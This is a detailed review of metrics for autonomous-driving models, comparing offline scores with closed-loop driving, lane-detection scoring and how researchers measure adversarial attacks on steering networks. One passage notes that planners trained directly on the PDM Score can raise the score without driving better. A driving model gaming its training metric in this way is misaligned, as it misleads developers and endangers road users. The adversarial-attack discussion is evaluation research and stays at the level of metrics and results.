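Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. High correlations are partly to be expected, because the PDM Score is a faster reimplementation of nuPlan's closed-loop score and measures nearly the same things with nearly the same formula. The comparison also left out lane keeping, which nuPlan's closed-loop score does not support, so it provides no evidence that the lane-keeping subscore predicts lane departures. Cao and colleagues do not claim a correlation with driving on real roads.

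Some "NAVSIM v2" scores leave out the recovery test. Cao and colleagues discourage applying the new formula to the original test scenes alone, but *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) reports that score, along with displacement error on nuScenes.

### What the Bench2Drive driving score measures

A harder test is whether the PDM Score predicts driving in a different simulator, scored with a different formula. Bench2Drive has 220 routes in CARLA, each about 150 metres long and with one dangerous situation. Its driving score, like the one Aich and colleagues used, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each violation. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. CARLA's own rules also apply a factor of 0.7 for driving too slowly, but Bench2Drive's standard rules count slow driving in a separate efficiency score.

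| Invented drive | Calculation | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian, finishes the route | 1 × 0.5 | 50 |
| Hits nobody, gets stuck after 40% of the route | 0.4 × 1 | 40 |
| Hits nobody, finishes, two penalties for slow driving (CARLA rules) | 1 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 49 |

A driving score measures how much of the task the car completed, with deductions for harm and rule violations, so a drive that injures someone can still score highest. An offline score can therefore predict the driving score well without predicting collisions or lane departures.

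A car that perceives nothing can also get a high score. *Comfortably Stuck* describes a test on ten of the routes with a car that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards points along the route. It scored 48.57, close to UniAD's 53.42 and VAD's 52.37. When the researchers stopped the default controller from replacing the planners' steering, VAD's score hardly changed, but UniAD's fell by nearly two thirds, to 19.76.

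The choice of speed also affects driving performance. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports results for one trained model using different rules to choose among the speeds it rated safe. Choosing the highest speed instead of the middle one raised efficiency from 176 to 253 but lowered the driving score from 74 to 70 and the success rate from 49% to 40%.

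### Eight methods on two benchmarks

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for methods that other researchers had tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The table shows the rank correlation between each offline score and the driving score. The 95% intervals are approximate and based on the number of methods.

| Offline score | Methods | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
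|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | 7 | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.54 |
| PDM Score | 8 | 0.90 | 0.55 to 0.98 |
| Progress | 8 | 0.83 | 0.31 to 0.97 |
| Drivable area | 8 | 0.71 | 0.01 to 0.94 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 | −0.20 to 0.92 |
| No at-fault collision | 8 | 0.45 | −0.37 to 0.88 |

For displacement error, a negative value means lower error goes with better driving. The correlation is not statistically significant (p = 0.43), and recalculating it from the seven pairs of values printed in the study gives −0.14 instead. But with only seven methods, the test could miss even a fairly strong relationship, so this result alone doesn't show that displacement error is useless.

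The PDM Score did much better. Of the 28 possible pairs of methods, it put 25 in the same order as the driving score. All three exceptions involve methods near the top:

- DriveSuprim had the highest PDM Score, 93.5, but SparseDriveV2 had the highest driving score.
- SafeDrive had a higher PDM Score than Hydra-NeXt but a lower driving score.
- SafeDrive also had a higher PDM Score than VADv2 but a lower driving score.

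Among the four methods with the highest PDM Scores, the method with the higher PDM Score has the lower driving score in two of the six pairs, so PDM Score is less useful for choosing between leading methods than a correlation of 0.90 suggests. Chance may explain some of these reversals, because repeated tests of the same model on Bench2Drive differ by about five points, and the driving scores in the three reversed pairs overall differ by six to nine.

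SafeDrive had the best subscores of all eight methods for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues say this is because it drives cautiously and loses points for being slow. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say these driving scores follow Bench2Drive's standard rules, which count slow driving separately. SafeDrive could still lose points for caution if it left routes unfinished.

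The low correlation for collision avoidance should also be interpreted cautiously. The eight methods all scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on this measure, and such a narrow range can lower a correlation, a problem known as range restriction. The result also depends heavily on one method, since removing SafeDrive raises the correlation from 0.45 to 0.67. The data are too limited to establish that progress predicts the driving score better than collision avoidance does.

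Wang and colleagues also tried simpler formulas, and the product of just the progress and drivable-area subscores, which ignores collisions, matched the full PDM Score's correlation of 0.90 with driving score. A high correlation with driving score is therefore weak evidence that an offline score predicts harm. To find out whether the PDM Score predicts harm, researchers would have to compare it with collisions and road departures per kilometre.

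The pairs also match methods rather than individual trained networks. NAVSIM uses real images, while Bench2Drive uses simulated ones and has its own training data, so developers normally train a separate network for each. A correlation between the benchmarks means that methods that do well on one tend to do well on the other. It is weaker evidence that a particular network's offline score predicts how that network will drive.

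The relationship may also weaken as developers train for the score. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers already commonly use the PDM Score directly as a training reward. A planner trained this way can learn to raise its score without driving better.

### A weaker result with the same networks

Aich and colleagues tested the PDM Score on the same 82 networks as their uncertainty-weighted error, comparing each network's offline score with its own driving score. The PDM Score's correlation with driving score was lower than on nuPlan and clearly below the 0.69 of their own metric. They attribute the lower correlation to the PDM Score's simplified assumptions about how other road users behave.

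The routes are about ten times as long as Bench2Drive routes, which probably contributed. A four-second plan covers only a small part of such a drive, and small errors have more time to compound.

More surprisingly, final displacement error correlated with driving score at more than 0.56 in this study, while the correlation across nuPlan's 83 planners was near zero. One likely reason is that all 82 networks were variants of a single design. They shared a controller and a general style of driving, so a larger error more often meant a worse network and less often a different but reasonable choice.

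### Within one model family

Waymo, which operates robotaxis, found a much closer link by comparing models that differed only in scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), the models' error on recordings and their number of failures when driving in simulation both fell along a power law as training compute increased. In a power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the failures by the same proportion. If ten times the compute cut them by 30%, for example, a hundred times would cut them by 51%. The curve for failures also has a floor that more compute alone would not get below.

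Within such a series, a developer can run a few small models in a driving simulator, fit the curve, and estimate how often a larger one will fail. The report concludes that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. But the curve applies to only one design, so it can't be used to predict how a different planner with the same error would drive.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports similar evidence for vehicle collisions and leaving the road, which are closer to harm than a driving score. It trained one kind of imitation model and one kind of reinforcement learning model on growing amounts of data. In simulation, the rates of both outcomes fell as the data grew. The imitation model's improvement levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

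These results cover only reductions in error that came from more compute and more data. Gao and colleagues' openpilot-based planner had lower error but more failures after longer training, and it also belonged to a single family of models.

### Asking people which plan is better

Waymo has also released a benchmark that replaces the single human path with human ratings. *WOD-E2E* (2025) contains 4,021 recordings (about 12 hours) of situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. People rated several possible trajectories, and the Rater Feedback Score measures how closely a plan matches the ones they preferred. The final score averages eleven categories of scenario, so a planner cannot do well by handling only the most common one.

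This addresses the problem with the parked cars. If the raters approved of both drifting left and changing lanes, a planner could plan either and score well, while drifting right would score badly. But the planner still doesn't drive, so the ratings don't test recovery. They also reflect what looks safe to a person, which may differ from what proves safe a few seconds later.

The leading methods on this benchmark have similar scores. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists the ten best published methods on the benchmark's hidden test, including SimWAM with 7.84 and FROST-Drive with 7.856. Researchers still report displacement error for the same dataset, and *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares planners using both measures.

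## What does a misclassification rate say about safety?

A misclassification rate gives every wrong answer the same weight, wherever it happens. In the one part of their study that used real driving, Codevilla and colleagues showed how much this can hide. They scored three networks from another research group on 1,816 dashboard-camera videos. For each frame, a network predicted one of four actions (accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right), and the prediction was correct if it matched what the human driver did. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

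| Network | All frames | Straight | Stop | Turns | Turns, weighted by speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward (no memory of earlier frames) | 78.0 | 90.0 | 72.0 | 32.4 | 27.7 |
| CNN + LSTM (with memory) | 81.8 | 90.2 | 78.1 | 49.3 | 43.2 |
| FCN + LSTM (with memory) | 83.3 | 90.4 | 80.7 | 50.7 | 44.4 |

The best network classified 83.3% of all frames correctly, but only 50.7% of those in turns. The three networks are almost equally accurate on straight roads but differ by 18 percentage points in turns. Judging from how the accuracy figures combine, turns make up less than a tenth of the frames, so they have little effect on overall accuracy. If the best network had got every turn wrong, it would still have scored about 79%, more than the feedforward network.

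Weighting the frames by speed lowers the best network's accuracy in turns to 44.4%, so its mistakes there were more common at higher speeds, when the car drifts further in the same time. But these networks never drove a car, and some of the mistakes may be harmless differences in timing. The table also doesn't show what a network chose instead of the correct turn. Continuing straight for a moment and turning the wrong way each count as one wrong frame.

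### Which class, and where

A confusion matrix supplies part of the missing information. For each correct class, it lists how often the classifier chose each possible class. Here are two invented classifiers, tested on the same 1,000 frames.

| Correct class | A: left | A: straight | A: right | B: left | B: straight | B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (100 frames) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
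| Straight (800 frames) | 30 | 740 | 30 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Right (100 frames) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

Classifiers A and B each get 60 of 1,000 frames wrong, a misclassification rate of 6%. Classifier A sometimes predicts a turn on a straight road, while Classifier B confuses left with right in bends.

Suppose the car travels at 15 m/s, the classifier decides ten times per second, and the software turns the steering wheel 20° left or right when the classifier outputs "left" or "right". Classifier A's mistakes are then steering errors of 20°, and Classifier B's are 40°. In the bicycle model, ignoring the time the steering takes to move, a car that steers the wrong way in a bend crosses a highway lane line after 0.6 seconds, or about six wrong frames in a row. A single wrong frame on a straight road moves the car about a centimetre sideways and leaves it pointing 0.7° off course, which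 the next few frames can correct.

Classifier A is safer only if its mistakes are scattered. If it chose "left" in 30 consecutive frames on a straight road, the car would cross the line after 0.9 seconds. A confusion matrix, like the misclassification rate, omits the order of the mistakes, so it cannot give the chance of a lane departure alone. It also does not show whether the car would drift onto a shoulder or into oncoming traffic.

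The effect of an error depends on where on the road it occurs, even when errors are equally large everywhere. In Lee's simulated tests, the car kept its lane for a whole lap when the added noise was small, but strayed from it in the curved sections when the noise exceeded about 2%.

Errors in production cars also differ in importance. The lane keeping display that Yang and colleagues studied can wrongly show "detected", which leaves the driver without a warning of poor perception, or wrongly show "not detected", which only gives an unnecessary warning. A single error rate for the display would count both errors equally.

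### How lane detectors are scored

Lane detectors predict positions, but the usual metrics count these predictions as either right or wrong. The most influential scoring rules come from a 2017 competition run by TuSimple, which developed self-driving lorries. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) examines whether these rules reflect how well a car would drive.

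TuSimple's accuracy compares a predicted lane line with the true one at a set H of image rows:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\text{tp}_i$$

Here tp is 1 if the predicted point is within 20 pixels of the true point in that row, and 0 otherwise. A whole line counts as correct if its accuracy is above 0.85. With 20 rows, for example, a line with 18 correct points passes and one with 16 fails. Precision is the share of predicted lines that are correct, recall is the share of true lines that the detector found, and the F1 score combines them:

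$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Sato and Chen point out that nobody has justified the limits of 20 pixels and 0.85 in terms of driving. A pixel also covers more road the further it is from the car. Twenty pixels cover 10 centimetres close to the car, where a 3.6-metre lane might be 720 pixels wide in the image, but a metre further ahead, where the same lane is 72 pixels wide. Each sampled point counts equally, although the controller depends more on the nearer ones.

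The scores also don't depend on which line is wrong. If a detector misses one of the four lane lines in an image and makes no other errors, precision is 1, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.86, whichever line it misses. The car can drive normally without the far edge of a neighbouring lane, but if the left line of its own lane is missing, the controller may use the next line to the left instead. With lanes 3.6 metres wide, this moves the calculated lane centre 1.8 metres to the left, onto the missed line, and the car steers towards it.

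### Letting the detector steer

Sato and Chen propose two scores based on the car's movement. The first is the end-to-end lateral deviation, or E2E-LD:

$$\text{E2E-LD} = \max_{t\le T_E}|L_t - C_t|$$

L is the car's sideways position, C is the position of the lane centre, and T_E is the length of the test, which here is 20 frames (one second). At each step, the detector finds the lane lines, openpilot's controller calculates the steering, and the bicycle model calculates the car's new position. The software then warps the recorded image to match that position, as NVIDIA's simulators do, and the loop repeats.

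This takes too much computation to repeat throughout training. The second score, the per-frame simulated lateral deviation or PSLD, therefore uses only one image:

$$\text{PSLD} = \frac{1}{T_p}\max_{1\le t\le T_p}|\tilde L_t - C_t|$$

The car steers by the detected lines for one frame and then follows the true lane centre for the rest of the T_p frames. L̃ is the car's simulated sideways position. PSLD measures how far one bad detection moves the car sideways if everything afterwards works, but it doesn't test whether the detector would recover. Vu and colleagues use a similar score in training.

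### Four detectors on the same road

The study compares one detector from each of four common types:

- SCNN decides for every pixel whether it belongs to a lane line.
- UltraFast picks one position for each line in each image row.
- PolyLaneNet predicts the coefficients of a curve.
- LaneATT starts from straight candidate lines and adjusts them sideways.

All four detectors were trained on TuSimple's images. To test their driving, Sato and Chen needed recordings with both labeled lane lines and data on the car's movement, so they annotated 2,000 frames from comma's public driving data. The frames form 100 one-second clips, all recorded at more than 30 mph (48 km/h). They also adapted the road-patch attack of Sato and colleagues to each detector, to push the car left in half the clips and right in the other half. They scored only the two lines of the car's own lane, so irrelevant lines did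 not affect the scores.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | E2E-LD | Accuracy, attack | F1, attack | E2E-LD, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.21 m | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.18 m | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 m | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.21 m | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.72 m |

In normal driving, PolyLaneNet's F1 score is far below SCNN's, but the car strays about equally far with either. Under attack, PolyLaneNet has the lowest F1 score and the smallest deviation. On the TuSimple images, the lines it predicted under attack stayed roughly parallel to the real ones, while SCNN's curved away. A controller can steer better with the parallel lines, even when more of their points are outside the 20-pixel limit.

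In normal driving, the average deviations are within the lane margin even on a local road (0.285 metres). Under attack, they exceed that margin but not the highway margin of 0.735 metres. However, these deviations are measured over one second, and an average driver needs 2.5 seconds to react. If a constant steering error caused PolyLaneNet's 0.38-metre deviation, the car would be 2.4 metres off centre after 2.5 seconds.

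### What the negative correlations mean

Sato and Chen also calculated, for each detector separately, how closely its scores followed its E2E-LD from clip to clip.

| Detector | Accuracy, normal | PSLD, normal | Accuracy, attack | PSLD, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | −0.65 | 0.93 | −0.13 | 0.96 |
| UltraFast | −0.58 | 0.54 | −0.24 | 0.93 |
| PolyLaneNet | −0.60 | 0.49 | −0.27 | 0.97 |
| LaneATT | −0.57 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

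In normal driving, the correlations between F1 and E2E-LD are similar to those for accuracy, between −0.55 and −0.60. E2E-LD is a distance from the lane centre, so a larger value means worse driving, and the negative correlations mean that each detector kept the car closer to the centre in clips where it was more accurate. PSLD is also a deviation, and it correlates positively with E2E-LD, which confirms the direction. Sato and Chen read the negative values the opposite way, as a warning that improving the usual scores may have made driving worse.

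In normal driving, the usual scores correlate fairly well with deviation. Accuracy accounts for 32% to 42% of the variation in deviation, and it has a stronger correlation than PSLD for every detector except SCNN. It also does better than the average distance between predicted and true lines seen from above, whose correlation averages 0.41. Sato and Chen attribute this weaker correlation to faraway points, which have large errors but little effect on the steering.

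The same misreading affects their search for better thresholds. For normal driving, they name 5 pixels and 0.9 as the best combination because it gives F1 the highest correlations, between −0.24 and 0.10. Those correlations are close to zero, so this version of F1 barely predicts the car's deviation, and the original thresholds work much better.

These results don't show that accuracy can identify the best detector. The correlations describe differences between clips for one detector, and four detectors are too few to calculate a useful correlation across detectors. The detectors' average deviations in normal driving also differ by only 3 centimetres.

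Sato and Chen also trained the four detectors on more of comma's recordings. In normal driving, PolyLaneNet's accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 and its deviation fell from 0.20 to 0.13 metres. Under attack, its accuracy rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.62, but its deviation grew from 0.38 to 0.54 metres. This is some evidence that better accuracy goes with better driving only in the kind of conditions a detector has trained on.

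### Why the link weakens under attack

Sato and Chen report no significant link between the usual scores and deviation under attack. That claim is slightly too strong, because three of the eight correlations (two for accuracy and one for F1) are statistically significant and have the expected sign. But even the strongest, −0.28, accounts for only 8% of the variation.

A likely reason is that the scores count any point more than 20 pixels off as one mistake, whether it is off by 25 pixels or 200. In normal driving most errors are small, so the share of wrong points still gives some idea of their size. But an attack can move many points a long way in the same direction, the kind of error that takes a car out of its lane.

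PSLD's very high correlations under attack are partly a result of how the researchers calculated it. For a given frame, they first simulated the attacked drive up to that frame, so PSLD starts from a position that already includes some of the drift it is supposed to predict. In normal driving, they used images from the human driver's path, so the correlations of 0.38 to 0.93 are a fairer test of what PSLD can predict from recordings alone.

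### Scores that include the lane margin

A lane detection error is easier to interpret when compared with the room the car has. The Lane Safety Metric in *LSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison using the centre line between the two detected lane lines. As the distance between that line and the true centre grows from zero to 80% of the lane margin, which is 0.59 metres for the Toyota RAV4 in a highway lane, the sideways part of the score falls from 1 to 0.8. Beyond that, the score depends on what the car could hit in the neighbouring lane and how fast, and it can drop to zero. A brief outlier has no effect, because the error must last for the distance the car covers during the system's processing delay. The final score also depends on whether the system detects the lane far enough ahead for the car to brake.

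Two constructed cases show how the safety score differs from F1. In the first, the detected right-hand line is wrong for about 10 metres and would lead the car onto a pavement at 50 km/h. Precision is about 83% and recall about 100%, but the safety score is zero. In the second, both detected lines are wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions. Precision and recall are close to zero, but the centre line is off by only a fifth of the margin, so the safety score is 0.95.

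The pattern also appeared with real detectors in CARLA. LaneATT had F1 scores of 0.82 on one motorway and 0.80 in one town, but its average safety scores were 0.97 and 0.59. Many of the low scores in towns came from frames in which the detector found no lane, which count as zero. A real controller can often continue for a few frames using earlier detections, so the length of each gap matters more than the total number of empty frames.

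*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) combines a version of this metric with a safety score for detecting road users. It penalizes a lane error more heavily if the wrongly detected lane contains a vehicle or pedestrian that the system has also missed. In simulated drives that ended in collisions, the average F1 score for lanes was 0.87 and the average lane safety score was 0.54. But the detector was artificial and had small sideways errors, so its limited range probably explains much of the low safety score.

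Both studies show that the new safety scores disagree with F1, and the reasoning behind the scores is plausible. But neither study let the detectors steer, so neither establishes that the scores predict lane departures better than F1 does.

### What researchers use now

Most recent work has kept the older kind of score. *LanePerf* (2025) calls F1 the most commonly used measure for lane detection. *Lane Departure Accident Prevention in Foggy Conditions* (2025) applies TuSimple's limits of 20 pixels and 85% to one of its datasets. It also uses the other common rule, which draws each line 30 pixels wide and counts a prediction as correct if its overlap with the true line is more than half of the area the two cover together. *GFSR* (2026) reports F1 at this threshold of 0.5 and at a stricter one of 0.75. A predicted line parallel to the true one can be off by about 10 pixels at the first threshold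 and about 4 at the second. F1 gives all lane lines the same weight at both thresholds.

Detectors that locate lane lines in three dimensions can be scored in metres instead. In *TopoBDA* (2024), a line counts as correct if at least 75% of its points are within 1.5 metres of the true line, or within 0.5 metres in a stricter version. *TaCarla* (2026) also uses a 75% rule. A limit of 1.5 metres is about twice the highway margin. If a detector placed both lines of a lane 1.4 metres too far left, they would count as correct, but a car that followed them would be well over the true left line. *TopoBDA* also reports sideways errors separately for points nearer and further than 40 metres, which is more useful for judging steering. *Pandar128 dataset for lane line detection* (2025) introduces an F1 score for sideways accuracy seen from above, because vehicle control depends on it.

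Some researchers now add driving tests to the usual scores. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, studied shadows, reflections, traffic and road damage that can hide lane lines or look like them. Under TuSimple's scoring rules, road damage lowered the accuracy of seven detectors by an average of only 2.59 percentage points, the least of the four categories, while shadows lowered it by 7.20. But in simulation, road damage made openpilot stray more than 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds in 92.31% of frames. Openpilot was not one of the seven detectors, so we cannot tell from these results how a given drop in accuracy affects driving.

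A test in which a version of LaneATT guided a small robot comes closer. On a model road, the robot completed 32 of 40 runs without added shadows or road damage, and 9 of 40 with them. On simulated images, shadows and road damage had lowered the accuracy of a smaller LaneATT model by 6.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The robot's software contributed to the difference. It chose between left, straight and right according to which part of the image contained the lane centre, so a small shift in the detected centre near a boundary between parts could produce the wrong command.

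## How is the effect of an attack on a steering regressor measured?

An attack alters what a model sees, for example by changing pixels or placing a printed pattern beside the road, to make its output wrong. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the model assigns a different class. A steering regressor outputs an angle, and almost any change to an image moves that angle a little, perhaps from 3.00° to 3.01°, so researchers have to decide how large a change counts as success.

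Researchers also have to decide what to compare the attacked output with. Some use the angle the human driver steered, and others use the model's own output on the unaltered image. Suppose the human steered 4°, and the model predicts 2° on the original image and 4° under attack. The attack has changed the model's output by 2° but reduced its error relative to the human's angle from 2° to zero.

In the formulas below, a is the recorded angle, f(x) is the model's output on the original image, and f(x′) is its output on the altered one.

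### Sorting angles into classes

One solution is to turn the problem back into classification. Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, did this with the Udacity recordings, using a threshold of 0.15 on the scaled steering angle to label 70% of the images "straight" and 15% each "left" and "right". The paper gives the scaling factor as 1/25, so 0.15 corresponds to 3.75°. They trained two networks to predict these classes and attacked each with 300 images, trying to produce each of the two wrong classes for every image. All the attacks succeeded when there was no limit on how much the images could change.

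This gives a clear success rate, but like any misclassification rate for a regressor, it depends on where the class boundaries are. A change from 3.7° to 3.8° moves an angle into another class, while a change from 4° to 40° does not. Only a switch between left and right guarantees a minimum change, which is 7.5° here.

### Growth of the squared error

For a network that outputs the angle itself, Chernikova and colleagues divided the squared error on the altered image by the squared error on the original:

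$$R = \frac{(f(x')-a)^2}{(f(x)-a)^2}$$

R has no unit, so it avoids confusion between steering-wheel degrees, front-wheel degrees and normalised values. Across 100 images, the median was 2.43, a tenth of the images had ratios above 20.88, and the highest was 69. The paper's summary leads with the 69, which comes from a single image. R compares squared errors, so it makes the change in steering look larger than it is. A ratio of 69 means the error became 8.3 times as large, and the median ratio means it became about 1.6 times as large.

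A bigger problem is that R depends heavily on how accurate the original prediction was. In each row below, the attack moves the steering 2° further from the correct angle.

| Error before | Error after | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 2.1° | 441 |
| 0.5° | 2.5° | 25 |
| 1° | 3° | 9 |
| 4° | 6° | 2.25 |

The highest ratio belongs to the smallest final error. If the original prediction was exactly right, R is infinite for any change at all.

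The paper's own example shows that R is a poor measure of how much the steering changed. The attack changed a prediction by 2°, from −4.25° to −2.25°. Chernikova and colleagues give the original squared error as 0.0016, which is an error of 1° on their scale, so the correct angle was either −5.25° or −3.25°. In the first case, the error grew from 1° to 3° and R is 9. In the second, the attacked prediction is still 1° off, but on the other side of the correct angle, and R is 1.

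The paper gives the squared error after this attack as 0.05, which cannot be right. On the same scale, 0.05 is an error of 5.6°, but a change of 2° can raise an error of 1° to at most 3°, which is a squared error of 0.0144. That fits the paper's other statement that the highest squared error under attack was 0.014. The figures for the unattacked model are also hard to reconcile. Its MSE was 0.03 in training, but the highest squared error among the images chosen for the attack was only 0.002, so these images must have been unusually easy if both numbers are correct.

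If 0.014 is the true maximum, the image with the 69-fold increase had an error of at most 0.36° before the attack and at most 3° after it. The ratio alone is not enough to determine whether an error of that size is dangerous.

Other researchers report the MSE under attack directly. *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* (Nadella, Barua and colleagues, 2022) tests whether adding a network component that focuses on important parts of the image makes steering models more robust. Under the strongest attack on one model, the component lowered the MSE by about 42%, from 9.636 to 5.616.

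The paper gives angles in radians, so the typical error (the square root of the MSE) fell from 178° to 136°. Front wheels cannot turn that far, but if the angles are for the steering wheel of a car with a 15:1 steering ratio, the error at the front wheels fell from 12° to 9°. Even at 10 m/s, either error would take the example car from the earlier sections out of a highway lane about half a second after the steering reached that angle. If the values are normalised from −1 to 1, predicting full left when the correct answer is full right gives a squared error of only 4, so the network must be predicting values beyond the car's steering range. A 42% lower MSE may therefore make no difference to where the car goes.

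### A threshold for success

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, define success for a regressor with an adversarial threshold T. The attack success rate is the share of images on which the output changes by more than T:

$$\text{ASR}(T) = \frac{\text{number of images with } |f(x')-f(x)| > T}{\text{number of images}}$$

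They set T to 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. Four of their five attacks then succeeded on more than 90% of images with each of three models, while the fifth succeeded on 16% to 59%.

The paper gives two reasons for choosing 0.3. The success rates of all five attacks start to fall at that value, and a picture of a road marked with the tracks for deviations of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 shows the car clearly turning the wrong way at 0.3. The first reason concerns the strength of the attacks, not the danger to the car. The second is more relevant to danger, but the tracks don't account for speed or how long the deviation lasts.

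The threshold of 0.3 is high compared with the models' ordinary errors. Their root-mean-square errors were between 0.09 and 0.11, and a model that always predicted zero would have scored 0.207. An attack that made a model output zero on every image would count as successful only in bends where the model would otherwise have steered by more than 0.3. In gentler bends it would count as a failure, even though the car would drive straight instead of turning.

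Deng and colleagues compare two outputs of the same model for nearly the same image, so the model's normal error is present in both and doesn't justify a high threshold. A better baseline would be how much the output changes when random noise of the same strength as the attack is added to the image.

If 1 stands for 25°, as Ul Haq and colleagues interpreted the Udacity data, the threshold is 7.5°. A constant change in steering-wheel angle just below that takes the example car to the highway line in less than a second at 25 m/s, yet the success rate is zero. The limit calculated earlier for that speed, which leaves an average driver time to react, was 0.87°.

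One image in the paper shows how the number of successful attacks depends on the threshold T. The five attacks changed the model's output by 0.07, 0.31, 0.41, 0.51 and 0.72, so all five succeed at a threshold of 0.05, four at 0.3 and three at 0.35. The attack that reached 0.31 aims for a change equal to the threshold, so falling short of 0.35 here doesn't show that it couldn't have produced a larger change.

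The threshold also matters for the paper's advice to keep the details of driving models secret. Images designed to fool one model succeeded on another only 4% of the time on average. The advice may be good, but a change of 0.29 counts as a failure, so the 4% figure does not show that the other models would have stayed in their lanes.

### Average and largest change

*DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) measured how a pattern on a roadside billboard affects a steering model over a whole drive past it. The paper reported the average change in steering angle and the share of frames in which the change exceeded a threshold. A person drove the car past the billboard at 20 mph (32 km/h), and the researchers then ran the steering model on the video. Each test used a pattern meant to turn the car either left or right.

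| Light and intended direction | Average change | Frames above 19.8° |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, left | 8.9° | 32% |
| Sunny, right | 15.5° | 19% |
| Cloudy, left | 4.9° | 0% |
| Cloudy, right | 11.4° | 26% |
| Dusk, left | 26.4° | 100% |
| Dusk, right | 8.5° | 0% |

Which attack is stronger can depend on which of the two measures is used. In sunshine, the pattern for turning right caused a much larger average change than the one for turning left, but fewer frames exceeded the threshold. The left pattern in sunshine and the right pattern at dusk caused nearly the same average change, but a third of the frames exceeded the threshold in the first case and none did in the second.

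Zhou and colleagues did base their threshold on the movement of the car. They calculated how large an error would take it one metre off course in a third of a second, using

$$\text{distance off course} = v\,t\,\sin(\text{steering error})$$

This gives 19.8° at 20 mph, and 16.24° at 40 mph with 0.2 seconds between decisions. But the formula treats a steering error as a heading error, as Ul Haq and colleagues did. In the bicycle model at 20 mph, an error of 19.8° at the front wheels moves the example car 0.58 metres sideways between decisions, while the same error at the steering wheel moves it only about 4 centimetres.

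Here the simplification overestimates the displacement, whereas it underestimated the displacement for Ul Haq and colleagues, because the distances travelled differ. For an error at the front wheels, the formula and the bicycle model give the same displacement when the car has travelled about two wheelbases, or 5.4 metres for the example car. Zhou and colleagues considered a distance of about 3 metres, and Ul Haq and colleagues 22.5 metres.

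Some papers also show the change frame by frame, as *PhysGAN* (2019) does in its tests with roadside signs. This makes it possible to read off the largest change,

$$\max_i |f(x'_i)-f(x_i)|$$

The maximum can reveal a brief failure that an average would hide, but it can also come from a single frame. A change that short hardly moves a car whose software limits how fast the steering can turn, as openpilot's does. The full series of changes, with times and speeds, is much more useful than the maximum alone.

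### Change in a chosen direction

An attacker may want the car to turn a particular way. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, measure this with a signed average:

$$\text{ME} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\,\bigl(f(x'_i)-f(x_i)\bigr)$$

Here d is 1 if the attacker wants a larger output and −1 if the attacker wants a smaller one. Changes in the intended direction raise the score. The score does not use absolute values because attacks that turn the car the wrong way should lower it.

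The sign also helps judge danger, because it separates a steady pull from alternating errors. But an attack with a low signed score can still be dangerous. On one recording of a straight road, an older attack called DeepManeuver was supposed to steer right but changed the steering by an average of 4.2° to the left. It therefore scored worse than no attack, although the car could still leave its lane.

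Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on three driving models with 14 recordings. The average change in steering output was 29.2° and 25.6° for the two models that drive in CARLA, and 3.5° for the third, which was tested on real recordings. They acknowledge that a few extreme images can dominate such an average, and this seems to have happened with the third model. Its output changed by more than 28° on only 5.3% of images, but those images account for at least 1.5° of the 3.5° average.

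To show more than the average, the researchers also give success rates at four thresholds. These are the results for one of the CARLA models:

| Attack | 3.5° | 14° | 21° | 28° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAda | 96.3% | 89.5% | 76.5% | 45.4% |
| DeepBillboard | 83.3% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 34.3% |
| Perturbation Attack | 86.2% | 54.6% | 24.3% | 15.1% |

The same attack succeeds on nearly every image or on fewer than half, depending on the threshold. The threshold can also change which attack ranks higher, so a success rate at a single threshold can favour one attack over another. Perturbation Attack does slightly better than DeepBillboard at 3.5° and 14°, but only about half as well at 21°.

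Zhang and colleagues describe a conversion from radians to degrees, but their four thresholds are exactly 0.05, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 times 70°. This suggests that they multiplied a normalised output by a maximum steering angle of 70°. In a car whose front wheels turn by at most 34°, the same outputs would correspond to about half as many degrees.

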